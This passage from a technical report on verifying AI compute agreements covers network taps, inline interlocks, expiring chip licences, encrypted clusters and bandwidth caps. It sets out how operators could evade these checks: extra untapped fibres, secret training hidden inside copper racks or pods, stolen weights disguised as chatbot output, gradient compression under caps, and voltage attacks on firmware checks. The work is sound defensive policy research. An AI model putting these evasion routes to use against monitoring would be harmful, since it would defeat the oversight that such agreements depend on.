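4. A passive tap can't hold back data, and an inline device can.
5. So only an inline device can enforce the rule.

The first step is too narrow for an activity that lasts weeks, since stopping a training run halfway is still very useful. The second is true of any large training run. The third is wrong, because one can also stop the activity by stopping the chips, and the fourth is true by definition.

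An expiring licence uses both of these gaps. The tap stays passive, but the accelerators need regular permission to keep working, which the verifier grants only if the latest audit was satisfactory. In Basin and colleagues' terms, the verifier can control whether the accelerators keep working after the current licence expires, although it still can't control their traffic before then. If an operator cuts the fibres to the tap, the verifier stops receiving hashes and has a reason to withhold the next licence.

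*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small "security blocks" in each accelerator. Each block generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to the licence issuer. The issuer returns a licence that works only with that number, so the owner can't reuse an old one. The block checks the licence and adds to its usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and falls with each operation. When the allowance runs out, the block stops doing some small but essential job, such as routing data within the chip. The design stops chips by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips in a shielded room with no internet connection.

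Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic beside them. The design exists only on paper and would need new chips. For existing chips, Petrie and Aarne suggest that the manufacturer could change the firmware so that accelerators need occasional authorisation. That would be quicker to introduce but easier to defeat, for instance by disturbing the chip's voltage as it checks the firmware's signature.

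The licence check is arguably inline itself, because the chip's own operations depend on it. Some component must therefore be able to stop the work, but it doesn't need to read network traffic or keep up with it, and the monitor can remain passive.

Licences give their issuer a great deal of power. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that if one bloc of countries designed the licence mechanism for another bloc's chips, it could build in flaws that let it restrict those chips unexpectedly. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would guard against abuse but delay enforcement further.

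### How much work fits into the delay

How much the delay matters depends on how fast the cluster computes. Petrie and Aarne give the H100's peak speed as 1.98 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second. Training often uses 16-bit numbers, which the chip processes at about half that speed, and a large run might achieve 40% of the 16-bit peak, or about 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would then perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations per day and reach a cap of 10^26, the figure Petrie and Aarne use as an example, in 29 days.

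Suppose the operator says it only runs a chatbot but secretly uses a tenth of the cluster for training. It fills the gap in its records with invented chatbot answers, so a tenth of the records are false. The verifier makes 100 random challenges a day, each on recent traffic. On average, it finds the first false record on the tenth challenge, less than three hours after the training began.

A smaller secret run would take longer to find but would also do less work per day, and the two effects cancel out. On average, the operator completes C/k secret operations before a challenge first lands on a false record, where C is the cluster's daily capacity and k is the number of challenges per day. Here that is 3.5 × 10^22 operations, or 0.035% of the cap. The estimate assumes that the share of false records equals the share of computing power diverted, and that the facility replays each challenge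 immediately.

Most of the delay comes later. If the two sides take two weeks to rule out a technical fault, the secret run completes another 4.8 × 10^24 operations, about 5% of the cap. When the verifier then refuses to renew the licence, the operator has nothing left to hide and can use the whole cluster for training until the old licence expires.

| Time left on the licence | Operations by the whole cluster | Share of a 10^26 cap |
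|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3.5% |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10^25 | 24% |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^26 | 104% |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10^26 | 311% |

For comparison, 16,000 H100s training for 54 days, the scale of Meta's Llama 3 run, would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations at the same speed per chip. The example's cluster could do as many in nine days, and newer chips would take less time.

A three-month licence would therefore be useless against an operator willing to break the cap openly, while a one-day licence would be quite effective. More challenges would hardly shorten the delay, because sampling accounts for only a few hours of it. Frequent licences burden operators, especially if their chips have no internet connection. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering them through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, so that the data centre could receive licences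 without creating a route for data to leave.

Limiting a licence by operations, as Petrie does, would directly fix how much work the cluster could still do, whatever its speed. But Petrie and Aarne point out that if a chip measures its licence by use, the operator could leave it idle and save the allowance for later, so they suggest also requiring usage reports.

### Checking a rule in time

An inline device avoids this delay only if it can detect the breach while there is still something to block. It can do this for a computation cap, because the interlocks pass on a count of operations with the data and can stop the run at the limit. Petrie and Aarne's count is a list with a separate entry for each accelerator, which prevents double counting. If one accelerator does 2,000 operations, a second adds 1,000 and the result returns to the first, a single running total would count the first 2,000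 twice and give 5,000 instead of 3,000. For a million accelerators the list is about 30 MB, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators exchange.

The operator could still save its results, bring them back as "new" data and start again from zero. To delay this, Petrie and Aarne would have the interlock accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor had inspected the data or had recorded its hash at least three months earlier. They estimate that reaching 10^27 operations in stages of 10^26 would then take at least 30 months.

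Many other rules do not limit something a monitor can count. A monitor may need hours or weeks of traffic to tell whether a run uses reinforcement learning (training by reward), or whether several supposedly separate runs are parts of one. Any single exchange of gradients looks much the same in a permitted run as in a forbidden one. An edit automaton could in theory hold back all the traffic until the answer is clear, but that would stop the training, because each step needs the results of the one before.

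The amount of evidence is also a problem. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log of every operation would grow by about 10 KB per second for each accelerator. That is 1 GB per second for 100,000 accelerators, and for a million it is 10 GB per second, more than a solid-state drive can write. They therefore suggest splitting the analysis among many processors and perhaps running it only when the software saves a copy of the weights. An interlock that waits for such a check would, like an expired licence, stop the rest of the run after the breach has happened, but probably within hours instead of days or weeks.

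Declaring a computation in advance can give such rules a definite moment of breach. The operator describes the whole computation, the guarantee processor checks the description before the run starts, and the interlock blocks anything that departs from it. As in Schneider's substitution, a stricter rule that a monitor can enforce replaces the original. This approach suits computations whose steps are fixed from the start. Many large models use a "mixture of experts", in which the data determine which part of the model processes each token, and Petrie and Aarne note that an ordinary fixed description can't express that choice.

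Quick automatic checks have two further drawbacks. A false alarm in a passive audit leads to an investigation while the cluster keeps running, but a false alarm in an inline device can stop the cluster. Stopping a data centre with 100,000 GPUs for one day would waste 2.4 million GPU-hours. An automatic block also gives the operator instant feedback. Petrie and Aarne warn that an overt adversary could keep adjusting a forbidden workload until the classifier accepted it.

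Prevention matters most for the export of weights, because a copy cannot be recalled through any licence. Random challenges are also weakest against this breach. Cankaya and colleagues estimate, using deliberately high assumptions, that a data centre with 100,000 GPUs sends out about 40 GB of chatbot output per second. A one-terabyte model disguised as ordinary answers would equal 25 seconds of this output. A verifier making 3,200 random challenges over a year would have about a one in 400 chance of hitting any part of the theft.

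An inline gateway would also have trouble detecting the same disguise. To be sure that an answer was genuine, it would have to hold the answer until another computer had reproduced it. This would take about as much computing power as the original service and delay every user. Counting outgoing bytes is much easier. In a data centre that only trains models, little data needs to leave, so a gateway with a low limit could cut off a transfer of stolen weights partway through. A data centre that serves millions of users needs a limit above its normal output, and stolen weights could be sent out without exceeding it.

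## Whether the monitor sees and can read all the traffic

An export limit at the edge works only if every outgoing byte passes through the gateway that counts it. Hashes from network taps cover only the tapped links, and an interlock can hold back only data that enter its buffer. nacicankaya therefore lists "no bypass" first among the requirements for network taps, meaning that everything entering or leaving a server must pass through at least one tap. Someone must also be able to read the captured data, either immediately or later, and encryption can prevent that.

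### What a bypass does

If an operator runs an extra fibre between two racks without a splitter, the existing taps keep working and every hash the verifier challenges is still correct. What the taps recorded is still good evidence, but the record is incomplete and nothing in it shows the gap. The verifier can only infer that data are missing, for example because the declared work doesn't account for all the cluster's computing power, or because a captured result depends on data that never crossed a tapped link.

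Bypassing an interlock does more damage than bypassing a passive monitor, because the verifier loses control as well as the record. If the operator can send data and instructions to an accelerator by another route, the guarantee processor can't count or stop that work, and the operator can use the accelerator for anything.

Designers can make this kind of bypass less useful by making the accelerator depend on a secret that a break-in destroys. Petrie and Aarne describe a version that uses a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a secret key from tiny irregularities in a piece of hardware. That hardware could be a conductive mesh in the wall of the casing around the accelerator and its interlock. The key would decrypt the accelerator's firmware, or the finely tuned settings it needs to run. Cutting through the mesh to wire around the interlock would change the mesh's electrical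 properties and destroy the key, so the accelerator would stop working.

Under this scheme, an attacker who obtains the firmware once can unlock every captured device, and a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Deriving the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, so the casing would also need active sensors.

Encrypting links also limits what an operator gains by removing an interlock. If the interlocks encrypt everything that leaves their casings, an accelerator without its interlock can't exchange readable data with the rest of the cluster. It could still work alone, or with other accelerators that the operator has rewired after removing their interlocks.

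An accelerator doesn't depend on a passive tap to run. If the operator cuts the fibre to the monitor, the hashes stop but the accelerator runs as before. If the operator instead adds an untapped fibre, the hashes continue too. Expiring licences would make the accelerators depend on the verifier's approval, but the verifier would still have to discover the extra fibre before it had a reason to refuse a licence.

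### From the memory to the edge of the building

A monitor between accelerators captures the traffic at its own level of the network and any traffic on its way to a higher level. It misses traffic that stays at lower levels. The table lists the possible positions, starting at the accelerator's memory.

| Position | What a monitor there captures | What it misses | Most practical design |
|---|---|---|---|
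| High-bandwidth memory | Weights, activations, gradients, key-value cache | Intermediate steps inside the chip | Interlock built into new hardware |
| NVLink and similar links | Activations and gradients exchanged within a rack | Work that stays within one accelerator | Modified switch or retimer |
| Network card | Traffic between the server and the network | NVLink traffic, kernels from the server's own CPU | Interlock on a replacement card |
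| Fibres between groups of servers | Gradients, key-value caches | Everything exchanged within a group | Passive tap that samples |
| Storage network | Training data, models being loaded, checkpoints | Extra use of a model already in memory | Passive tap that hashes everything |
| Edge of the building | Prompts, commands, answers, exported files | All internal traffic | Inline gateway |

The two innermost positions are the most informative and the hardest to reach. Baker and colleagues point out that manufacturers package the memory with the AI chip, NVLink is proprietary, and both carry terabytes per second. A verifier could not add a monitor there without replacing or modifying some of the most advanced parts of the machine. Outside the server, bandwidths are closer to 100 GB/s, the specifications are more open, and the parts are easier to swap. But Baker and colleagues warn that taps there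 capture so much less that they might only supplement the replay of declared work rather than serve as an independent check.

Whether a passive tap is practical depends on the type of fibre. Many short links inside a 256-GPU unit use multimode fibre, which has a wide core and works with cheap lasers. nacicankaya calculates that these links have enough light for a splitter only if it diverts no more than 5% and the cable runs directly between the two machines, without patch panels. No suitable amplifier exists for the weak copy, so nacicankaya doesn't expect passive taps to work on these links. Links between units typically use single-mode fibre, which has a narrow core and can spare 5% or 10% of its light. These are design calculations, not tests on a working cluster, but they suggest that the lowest practical place for a splitter in most data centres is between the first and second layers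 of switches.

The storage network is easier to cover completely because it is idle most of the time. DeepSeek's documentation for its storage system shows peaks of about 40 GB/s but an average of about 3 GB/s. Several groups of servers could therefore share one set of hashing processors, as long as they didn't all load models at the same time. A tap there would catch an operator loading an undeclared model, but not one using a declared model for undeclared work.

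In principle, a perfect monitor at the edge would be enough, as nacicankaya notes, because the operator has to send instructions in and get results out. Such a monitor would have to prevent hidden messages in permitted traffic, which is very hard. Harack and colleagues suggest nesting the monitors, with one gateway for the building and another for each "pod", a group of dozens to hundreds of accelerators that work together. Data sent off-site would then leave traces in two places, and an attacker would have to defeat both gateways.

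Several taps along one path also help reveal unexpected routes. This is simplest if storage, computation and outside traffic each have their own cables. A cable's position is then good evidence of what it is for. Packet headers are less reliable evidence because the operator's software writes them and could falsify them.

### Copper racks and very large pods

The largest blind spots are groups of accelerators that can do a great deal of work without sending anything through an outer tap. The most common such group is now Nvidia's NVL72 rack, which connects 72 GPUs with copper. Nvidia said at a conference in Washington on December 1 that it was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, according to 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*. That is more than 72,000 GPUs if all of the racks are NVL72s. Vera Rubin racks are already running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft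 Azure, Oracle and Nebius, according to 钛媒体's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录*, which cites Nvidia's November results.

Whether an operator could hide a job inside one rack depends on the job's size. Meta's Llama 3 run took about 864,000 GPU-days on H100s. At the same speed per GPU, a single 72-GPU rack would need 12,000 days, or about 33 years. Even if each GPU in the rack were ten times as fast as an H100, the run would take more than three years. A run of that size would therefore need many racks, and its gradients would cross the fibres between them.

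A finished model is much easier to run secretly inside a rack. The weights of the largest Llama 3 model would fit in the memory of three Rubin GPUs. Small training runs, such as adapting an existing model to a new task, could also stay inside a rack.

Larger racks would widen the gap. nacicankaya warns that Nvidia's planned NVL576 system could train what counted as a frontier model in early 2026 without using any other rack. The warning depends on much faster accelerators, since each of the 576 would have to work 15 times as fast as an H100 to match the Llama 3 training run in 100 days. It may also be a few years early. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, reported a rumour in July that another of Nvidia's larger racks, the Kyber NVL144, would slip from 2027 to 2028. Nvidia said its roadmap was intact, but its chief executive did not address the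 rumour.

A Google pod can already contain more than 9,000 TPUs. If each were only as fast as an H100, the pod could match the Llama 3 run in 96 days, and taps on the links between pods would record none of that run's gradients. Some of the links inside a pod are optical, but they are unusually hard to split. Google sends light in both directions through the same fibre at the same wavelength, so a tap would need extra parts to separate the two signals, and these parts absorb light. Google's optical switches already cause much of the light loss that the links can tolerate.

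An operator who hides work in a rack or pod still has to get instructions in and results out. If the work uses an undeclared model, the model also has to get past the storage taps. nacicankaya therefore expects taps at the edge and on storage to become more important as copper racks grow.

Baker and colleagues suggest another check, which would test the accelerators' memory inside the rack. A network device that can send data, unlike a passive tap, could upload enough random numbers to fill most of that memory and then request them back. Memory that holds the random numbers can't hold a secret model at the same time. The operator might move the secret model elsewhere during the test, but a storage tap would record the transfer if the model went to network storage. The test would also interrupt legitimate work.

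### Reading one link at a time

Even where splitters work, they copy too much traffic to store in full. Baker and colleagues estimate that the full traffic from a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in between a tenth of a second and ten seconds. Tapping only some links would save money, but an operator could then route secret traffic over the others.

nacicankaya's design therefore has a splitter on every link between 256-GPU units, and a selector that reads one randomly chosen fibre at a time. Each unit has 256 such fibres. The splitters divert the same share of light whether or not anyone is reading it, so the operator can't tell from the live link which fibre the selector has chosen. The processors would record about 20 Gb/s, or 0.01% of the traffic these links can carry.

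Suppose the selector picks a new fibre every second. The chance that it misses one particular fibre n times in a row is

(255/256)^n.

After 1,000 picks, or about 17 minutes, the chance that the selector has never picked a given fibre is only 2%. A secret training run would use many fibres for weeks, so the selector would land on its traffic almost immediately. Sampling is poor at detecting one-off copies, because one fibre carrying 400 Gb/s can move a one-terabyte model in 20 seconds, and the chance that the selector picks that fibre in time is less than 8%.

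A small sample can be informative because most of the traffic consists of tensors, which are large arrays of numbers such as gradients, activations and parts of the key-value cache. A gradient depends on the model's current weights and all the text in the batch. Changing one sentence would slightly change a huge number of the gradient's values, so two different computations would practically never produce the same gradient. According to nacicankaya, one slice of a key-value cache can likewise act as a fingerprint for tens of thousands of tokens.

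To check a captured tensor, the verifier needs to know which part of the computation it came from. The operator would attach a short label to each transfer, giving its job, tensor type, model layer and training step. A secure facility would then load the declared checkpoint from just before that step, rerun the step on the declared data, and compare the result with the captured numbers. If the label were false, the facility would compare the captured tensor with the wrong one and find a mismatch. Without labels, the facility would have to search all the intermediate results of the replay for a match.

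Hashes work less well here than at the edge because rounding can stop an honest replay from matching exactly. The operator also can't store all the internal traffic for later comparison. nacicankaya therefore suggests that the taps keep the sampled tensors themselves, so that the facility can accept a close match. Exact replay from detailed logs is a more speculative alternative.

A match shows only that one sampled transfer came from declared work, so the verifier still needs an account of the cluster's total computing power. Baker and colleagues would also like to show that the cluster ran only the code the operator declared, by comparing that code with the logged data and kernels, but they describe this as an unsolved problem.

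### Making the monitored path the only path

Neither a splitter nor an interlock can show that no other cable exists. Ruling out other cables requires inspecting the building and using hardware that is difficult to open unnoticed. The gateway design by Cankaya and colleagues assumes that the facility is physically monitored and that the accelerators connect to the outside only through the gateway.

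Harack and colleagues borrow methods from nuclear arms control to make this assumption credible. Inspectors would compare the building, the machines and the cables with the declared plans. Cameras and other sensors would then watch for changes, and guards would check whatever passes through the doors. Inspectors would return at random times, when the operator wants to replace equipment, and whenever the verifier demands a visit. Tamper-evident seals would suit both sides, because most of them reveal nothing about what the chips are computing.

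*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, while most technical methods need years of research. The obstacle is political, because a state would have to let its rival's inspectors into its data centres.

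Data could also leave without a cable. nacicankaya reviewed experiments in which researchers extracted data from isolated computers using radio, sound, light or heat. One of the fastest methods, which picks up radio emissions from memory circuits, reached about 1,000 bits per second at three metres in a laboratory. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take more than 250 years to transmit. A hidden radio transmitter or a drive in someone's pocket would be far more useful to the operator, so the guards at the doors matter.

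A secure enclosure narrows the problem because only a few known cables cross its boundary. The best existing examples protect small cryptographic devices. Petrie and Aarne found only four products with the highest rating under the US standard for such hardware, and they think that states could probably defeat even the best enclosures available. But breaking into one enclosure may not help an attacker much if a large training run requires breaking into hundreds undetected.

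Designers can choose almost any size for the enclosure:

- A single chip. Attackers would need specialised tools such as a focused ion beam, and the protection could start early in the supply chain. But the enclosure must let up to 1,200 watts of heat escape, and all the links leaving the chip are outside the protected area.
- A rack or pod. Standard rack dimensions make this quicker to design, and the NVLink traffic stays inside. An attacker who gets in reaches every accelerator at once.
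- A shipping container. Harack and colleagues suggest this for armed forces that want to keep the location of their computers secret. Inspectors would check the contents before the operator moved the container.
- The whole data centre. This is the fastest option and needs no changes to the machines, but it has the most doors, cables and staff to watch.

Containers of AI hardware may soon be common for reasons other than verification. 박 reports that Nvidia and Foxconn plan to sell one that holds seven Vera Rubin racks, or 504 GPUs at 72 per rack. Assembling it in a factory is meant to cut construction time from about six months to as little as 14 days. Inspecting and sealing a unit in a factory would also be easier than in a finished data centre.

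Repairs limit how large a sealed enclosure can be. If each GPU had an illustrative 5% chance of needing replacement in a given year, a 72-GPU rack would have a 97.5% chance of needing at least one. Either an inspector attends each repair, or the operator installs spare GPUs and leaves the broken ones in place. Petrie and Aarne think spares would work better in an NVL72, where every GPU connects to central switches, than in Google's grid of TPUs, where a dead chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

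The size of the enclosure also determines what a monitor at its boundary can miss. The monitor can check every exchange between accelerators if each chip has its own enclosure, but if the enclosure is a whole rack, it checks only what enters and leaves the rack, and the verifier has to accept not knowing what the 72 GPUs inside send one another.

### Encrypted links

A tap on an encrypted link records ciphertext, the scrambled form of the data. The tap can still hash the ciphertext, which commits the operator to it, but the hash is useful only if someone can later show what the ciphertext contains.

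Operators can usually decrypt recorded traffic for a verifier, because their own servers hold the keys. Connections typically use a temporary session key, which the operator can store instead of deleting. If the verifier later challenges a hash, the operator delivers the stored ciphertext and the key to the secure facility. The facility checks that the ciphertext matches the hash, decrypts it and replays the work. By then the session is over, so the key can't expose any live traffic.

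Trusted execution environments prevent this by design, because they hide the session keys from the operator. If the hardware deletes a key when the session ends, neither the operator nor the manufacturer can recover it, so an honest operator could not answer the challenge.

Baker and colleagues suggest leaving the protected mode off in normal operation or, if the hardware allows it, having the hardware disclose its keys to the facility. For the second option, Harack and colleagues add that the protected software should generate a separate key for each job, because revealing the chip's permanent key would undermine the proof of the chip's identity. An inline device could also decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again, but nacicankaya considers this more complex and likely to slow the link.

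Turning off encryption removes a defence against dishonest staff at the data centre. nacicankaya replies that taps at the edge would partly make up for this by recording any customer data that staff send out. Those records would help customers discover a theft afterwards, but encryption could have prevented staff from reading the data at all.

For now, most links between accelerators are unencrypted. In April 2026, nacicankaya reported that Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, AMD's Instinct and the chips made by Cerebras and Groq did not encrypt them. Nvidia is the exception and plans to extend its trusted execution environments across CPUs, GPUs and NVLink. Its older Hopper chips encrypt data in software before sending it over the PCIe bus, which slows transfers. Blackwell can encrypt data in hardware as it moves, but the CPU must support this too, and the B200 uses a version of PCIe that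 lacks the necessary standard. nacicankaya did not expect efficient encryption between servers before the Rubin generation. Rubin racks are now shipping in large numbers, so the April account of how much traffic is readable could soon be out of date.

Whether a monitor at the data centre's edge can read the traffic depends on where the operator decrypts it. nacicankaya says that cloud companies usually remove the internet's standard encryption at sites closer to users, so data often reach the data centre in readable form. In their later paper, Cankaya and colleagues instead assume that traffic arrives encrypted and a server just inside the building decrypts it. They would place their gateway directly behind this server, where the data are readable but have not yet reached the accelerators. If the operator also encrypts its internal links, the gateway hashes ciphertext and the operator must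 keep the keys.

### An interlock inside the encrypted boundary

An interlock can avoid the problem because the same device monitors the accelerator's traffic and then encrypts it. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the guarantee processor checks outgoing data before the interlock encrypts them, and the interlock at the other end decrypts them. A tap on the fibre between the two would record only ciphertext, but the guarantee processors on either side could read everything.

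This works only if the accelerator doesn't encrypt the data first. Nvidia's H100 can already encrypt what it sends over PCIe, and an interlock on the network card would then receive ciphertext, just as a tap would. To read the data, the interlock would have to be closer to the chip, or the manufacturer would have to provide the keys.

To speed up training, some network switches add gradients from several accelerators together as the data pass through, which they can't do with ciphertext. Petrie and Aarne would therefore give these switches guarantee processors too, so that they could decrypt the gradients, add them and encrypt the result. Each of these switches would then also hold readable data and need a secure enclosure.

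An operator can also encrypt data in software, within the computation itself, before the data reach any monitor. A well-placed interlock or an unencrypted link doesn't help with this. A passive audit can treat unexplained ciphertext as a failed challenge, because the operator has to show which declared computation produced it. An interlock has to decide immediately, and a simple check may not distinguish encrypted data from an ordinary tensor, since both can look like a long list of random numbers.

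## Limiting bandwidth and connections without reading the content

An interlock that can't distinguish ciphertext from an ordinary tensor can still count bytes and check where they are going. That is enough to enforce some rules, such as "these 128 accelerators may exchange data only with one another" or "this rack may send out at most 1 megabit per second". An inline device can block the first packet that breaks such a rule without anyone interpreting its contents. But these rules are substitutes for others, such as a ban on large training runs, so they are useful only if they stop the forbidden work and still allow the permitted work.

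### Approved groups of chips

Large training runs need thousands of accelerators with fast links between them. In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and others proposed limiting those links with a "fixed set", a group of chips that communicate fast with one another and very slowly with everything else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work. Each chip in a set, or pod, would be authorised to connect only to the others in it. A root of trust, a small protected circuit that the other checks rely on, would look for altered firmware or extra chips and disable the pod if it found any.

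The pod could still train a model by itself, but not a very large one. Its 128 H100s would need decades to repeat Meta's Llama 3 training run at the same speed per chip.

A fixed set of chips is a problem when chips break and need replacing. If 5% needed replacing each year, a 128-chip pod would need about six new chips a year, and O'Gara and colleagues list how to admit replacements securely as an open question. They also describe an adjustable cap, under which each chip checks the cryptographic identity of its partners and refuses to communicate with more than a set number, which only a regulator could change. This cap is more flexible than a fixed set, but an attacker could try to forge the instruction that raises it.

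It is also unclear which component should enforce the limit. Cluster management software has a map of the whole network, but the operator runs it and could tamper with it. A single chip, network card or switch is easier to protect, but it has information only about its immediate neighbours. Encryption avoids the problem, because the data's route doesn't matter if only approved chips can read the data.

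### Forming an encrypted cluster

Petrie and Aarne describe a protocol for this. Each device has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to it, and a private key, which is the only key that can decrypt the message. This method is slow, so the devices use it only to exchange session keys for faster encryption.

1. Declare. The operator submits a graph showing which devices may send data to which others. Each device has a unique ID.
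2. List. The guarantee processor at each device finds its own recipients in the graph.
3. Approve. It asks an outside authority for permission to send to them. The authority returns a certificate and the recipients' public keys, and can attach limits on bandwidth or time.
4. Make a key. The guarantee processor generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data.
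5. Share the key. It encrypts the session key with each approved recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. Check the sender. Each recipient decrypts the session key, and can check that the sender has approval too.
7. Connect. The recipient loads the session key into the circuit that decrypts incoming data.

An accelerator outside the approved group may still receive the traffic, but can't decrypt it. In a decentralised version, the third step uses a local table of public keys, and nobody has to give permission. In the version with an outside authority, the verifier gets a report of every cluster before work starts.

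Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, because accelerators often send the same data to many others. But an attacker who breaks into one recipient can then read or forge all traffic from the devices that send to it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a hash of their past traffic with their private keys, which would expose forgeries but not eavesdropping.

A few compromised devices could do even more damage if they connected clusters that are supposed to be separate. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an operator could run copies of a model on several such clusters and pass the averaged gradients through these devices. The operator would then have to break into only a few devices, whereas a licence on every chip would require breaking into every chip.

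### What the encryption costs

Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost for AES-GCM, a common method that both encrypts data and shows whether anyone has changed them. They assume about 50 operations per byte for encryption and half as many again for authentication, or 75 in total. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second, so the share of its computing power needed is

bandwidth in bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15).

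| Traffic to encrypt | Bandwidth | Share of an H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | about 3% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3,000 GB/s | about 11% |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | about 0.5% |

The published PCIe formula mistakenly repeats the memory bandwidth, but the 0.5% result is correct for 128 GB/s. All three figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated circuits might do better. The delay could also be small, because the circuit can prepare most of the cipher before the data arrive, but Nvidia's existing encryption for the H100's PCIe traffic does add latency.

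Encrypting only the traffic that leaves a server adds little overhead, and network cards with encryption circuits already handle up to 800 Gb/s. Encrypting memory traffic would add substantial overhead. For an interlock that can't keep up with the traffic, Petrie and Aarne suggest authenticating random parts of it, which would make forgery risky but wouldn't keep the data secret.

### Caps that allow inference and hinder training

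A bandwidth cap doesn't require the verifier to know which chips are communicating. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals that could support international AI agreements, five of which include limits on bandwidth or latency.

The US export rules of 2022 used the speed of a chip's links as one test of whether companies could sell it to China. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* says the government dropped this test in 2023 because it was too easy to game. This precedent is discouraging, but the old limit applied to a chip's specifications, while the caps proposed for verification would apply to links in use and would be far lower.

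Scher and Thiergart worked out an example for pods of 128 H100s, the number that held one copy of the largest Llama 3 model during most of its training. In ordinary training, each pod sends and receives a full set of gradients, about 812 GB, every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s in each direction. A pod that answers users only needs to exchange tokens. At 40,000 tokens per second and 17 bits per token, it needs 85 KB/s, about 1.5 million times less.

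One proposal is to cap bandwidth at 1 Mb/s, or 125 KB/s, in each direction. A physical switch would set each pod's connection to either this speed or the normal one, and inspectors could check the switch in person or by camera without learning anything about the operator's code. Loading the model at the lower speed would take 75 days, so the switch would have to allow full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours.

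The operator can get around a cap by exchanging gradients less often or compressing them. In DiLoCo (2023), each pod trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the pods average their changes. Exchanging every 500 steps worked well in experiments on a model with 150 million weights. With 1.1 billion weights, results were slightly worse than normal at 125 steps and worse again at 500. Other researchers compressed gradients 117-fold while adapting an existing model. Scher and Thiergart assume that an operator could combine a 100-fold saving from each method, which would reduce the 131 GB/s to 13.1 MB/s. Their cap would still make such a run about 100 times slower.

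More recent evidence comes from Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, who tested the idea on two rented servers with two A100 GPUs each. They measured these average or peak rates between the servers:

| Work | Traffic between servers |
|---|---|
| Training a model with 8 billion weights | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
| Answering text requests | about 10 KB/s on average |
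| Generating images | peaks of about 700 KB/s |

Video needed less bandwidth than images because each clip took so long to compute. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a hard limit of 1 MB/s for this small cluster, eight times Scher and Thiergart's limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's own prototype raised alarms instead of blocking traffic, but they report that another group, Amodo, built a limiter for individual server trays using programmable network cards.

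They also trained the model with DiLoCo, exchanging changes every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. At 1 MB/s, sending 10 TB would take 116 days, and 100 GB would take 28 hours. Without a cap, ordinary training sends 10 TB in an hour or so. DiLoCo makes a run of this size possible under the cap, but at least 20 times slower than normal. The experiment didn't combine DiLoCo with compression, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that newer methods, such as Streaming DiLoCo from 2025, may need even less communication.

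For a larger model, the margin depends heavily on the cap. The next table applies the two proposed limits to a 128-GPU pod training the largest Llama 3 model, with gradients compressed 100-fold to about 8 GB.

| Cap per pod | Time to send one compressed set of gradients | Training steps in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MB/s | 2.3 hours | about 1,300 |
| 125 KB/s | 18 hours | about 10,500 |

At 125 KB/s, the pods would have to train for 20 times as many steps between synchronizations as in the DiLoCo experiments. At 1 MB/s, they would need less than three times as many, which is uncomfortably close to the number used in those experiments.

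A lower cap may not be practical, because inference is getting faster. Based on the DeepSeek figures used for the 0.77 Gb/s estimate, 128 GPUs would produce about 190,000 tokens per second. Even if each token were sent as only a 17-bit number, this would take 3.3 Mb/s, more than three times Scher and Thiergart's cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 current GPUs could need 1.4 MB/s, which exceeds the limit they chose for their test cluster.

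They estimate that training produces roughly 100,000 times as much traffic as inference for a model of DeepSeek-R1's size. The 100-fold reduction they measured would lower that ratio to 1,000 to one. If Scher and Thiergart's 10,000-fold reduction worked on large models, the ratio would fall to ten to one, and a state might well accept a secret training run at a tenth of normal speed. Bandwidth caps therefore look effective against the methods tested so far, but the verifier would have to review the caps as training methods improve.

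An operator could also divide the model's layers among pods and send activations from one pod to the next. This needs less bandwidth than exchanging gradients but still far more than the cap allows. Scher and Thiergart consider a very deep model whose activations contain only 5,000 numbers per token. At 125 KB/s the pods could process 12.5 tokens per second. With 100-fold compression they could process 1,250 tokens per second, which is still about 2,000 times slower than the Llama 3 run.

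The occasional full-speed periods are also a weakness, because an operator could use one to exchange 48 hours of accumulated changes. At Llama 3's pace, though, the pods would have trained separately for 28,000 steps by then. Allowing full speed only for incoming data would be safer and would still let operators load models, which sends almost nothing out. A hidden radio link could also carry enough data for some kinds of distributed training, so Scher and Thiergart suggest putting each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

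Some legitimate services would have to change. DeepSeek, for example, would have to put its prefill and decoding servers in the same pod because they exchange key-value caches. A cap would also do little against training that consists mostly of inference. If a developer uses most of its computing power to generate text for a model to learn from, the pods can do that part of the work at full speed.

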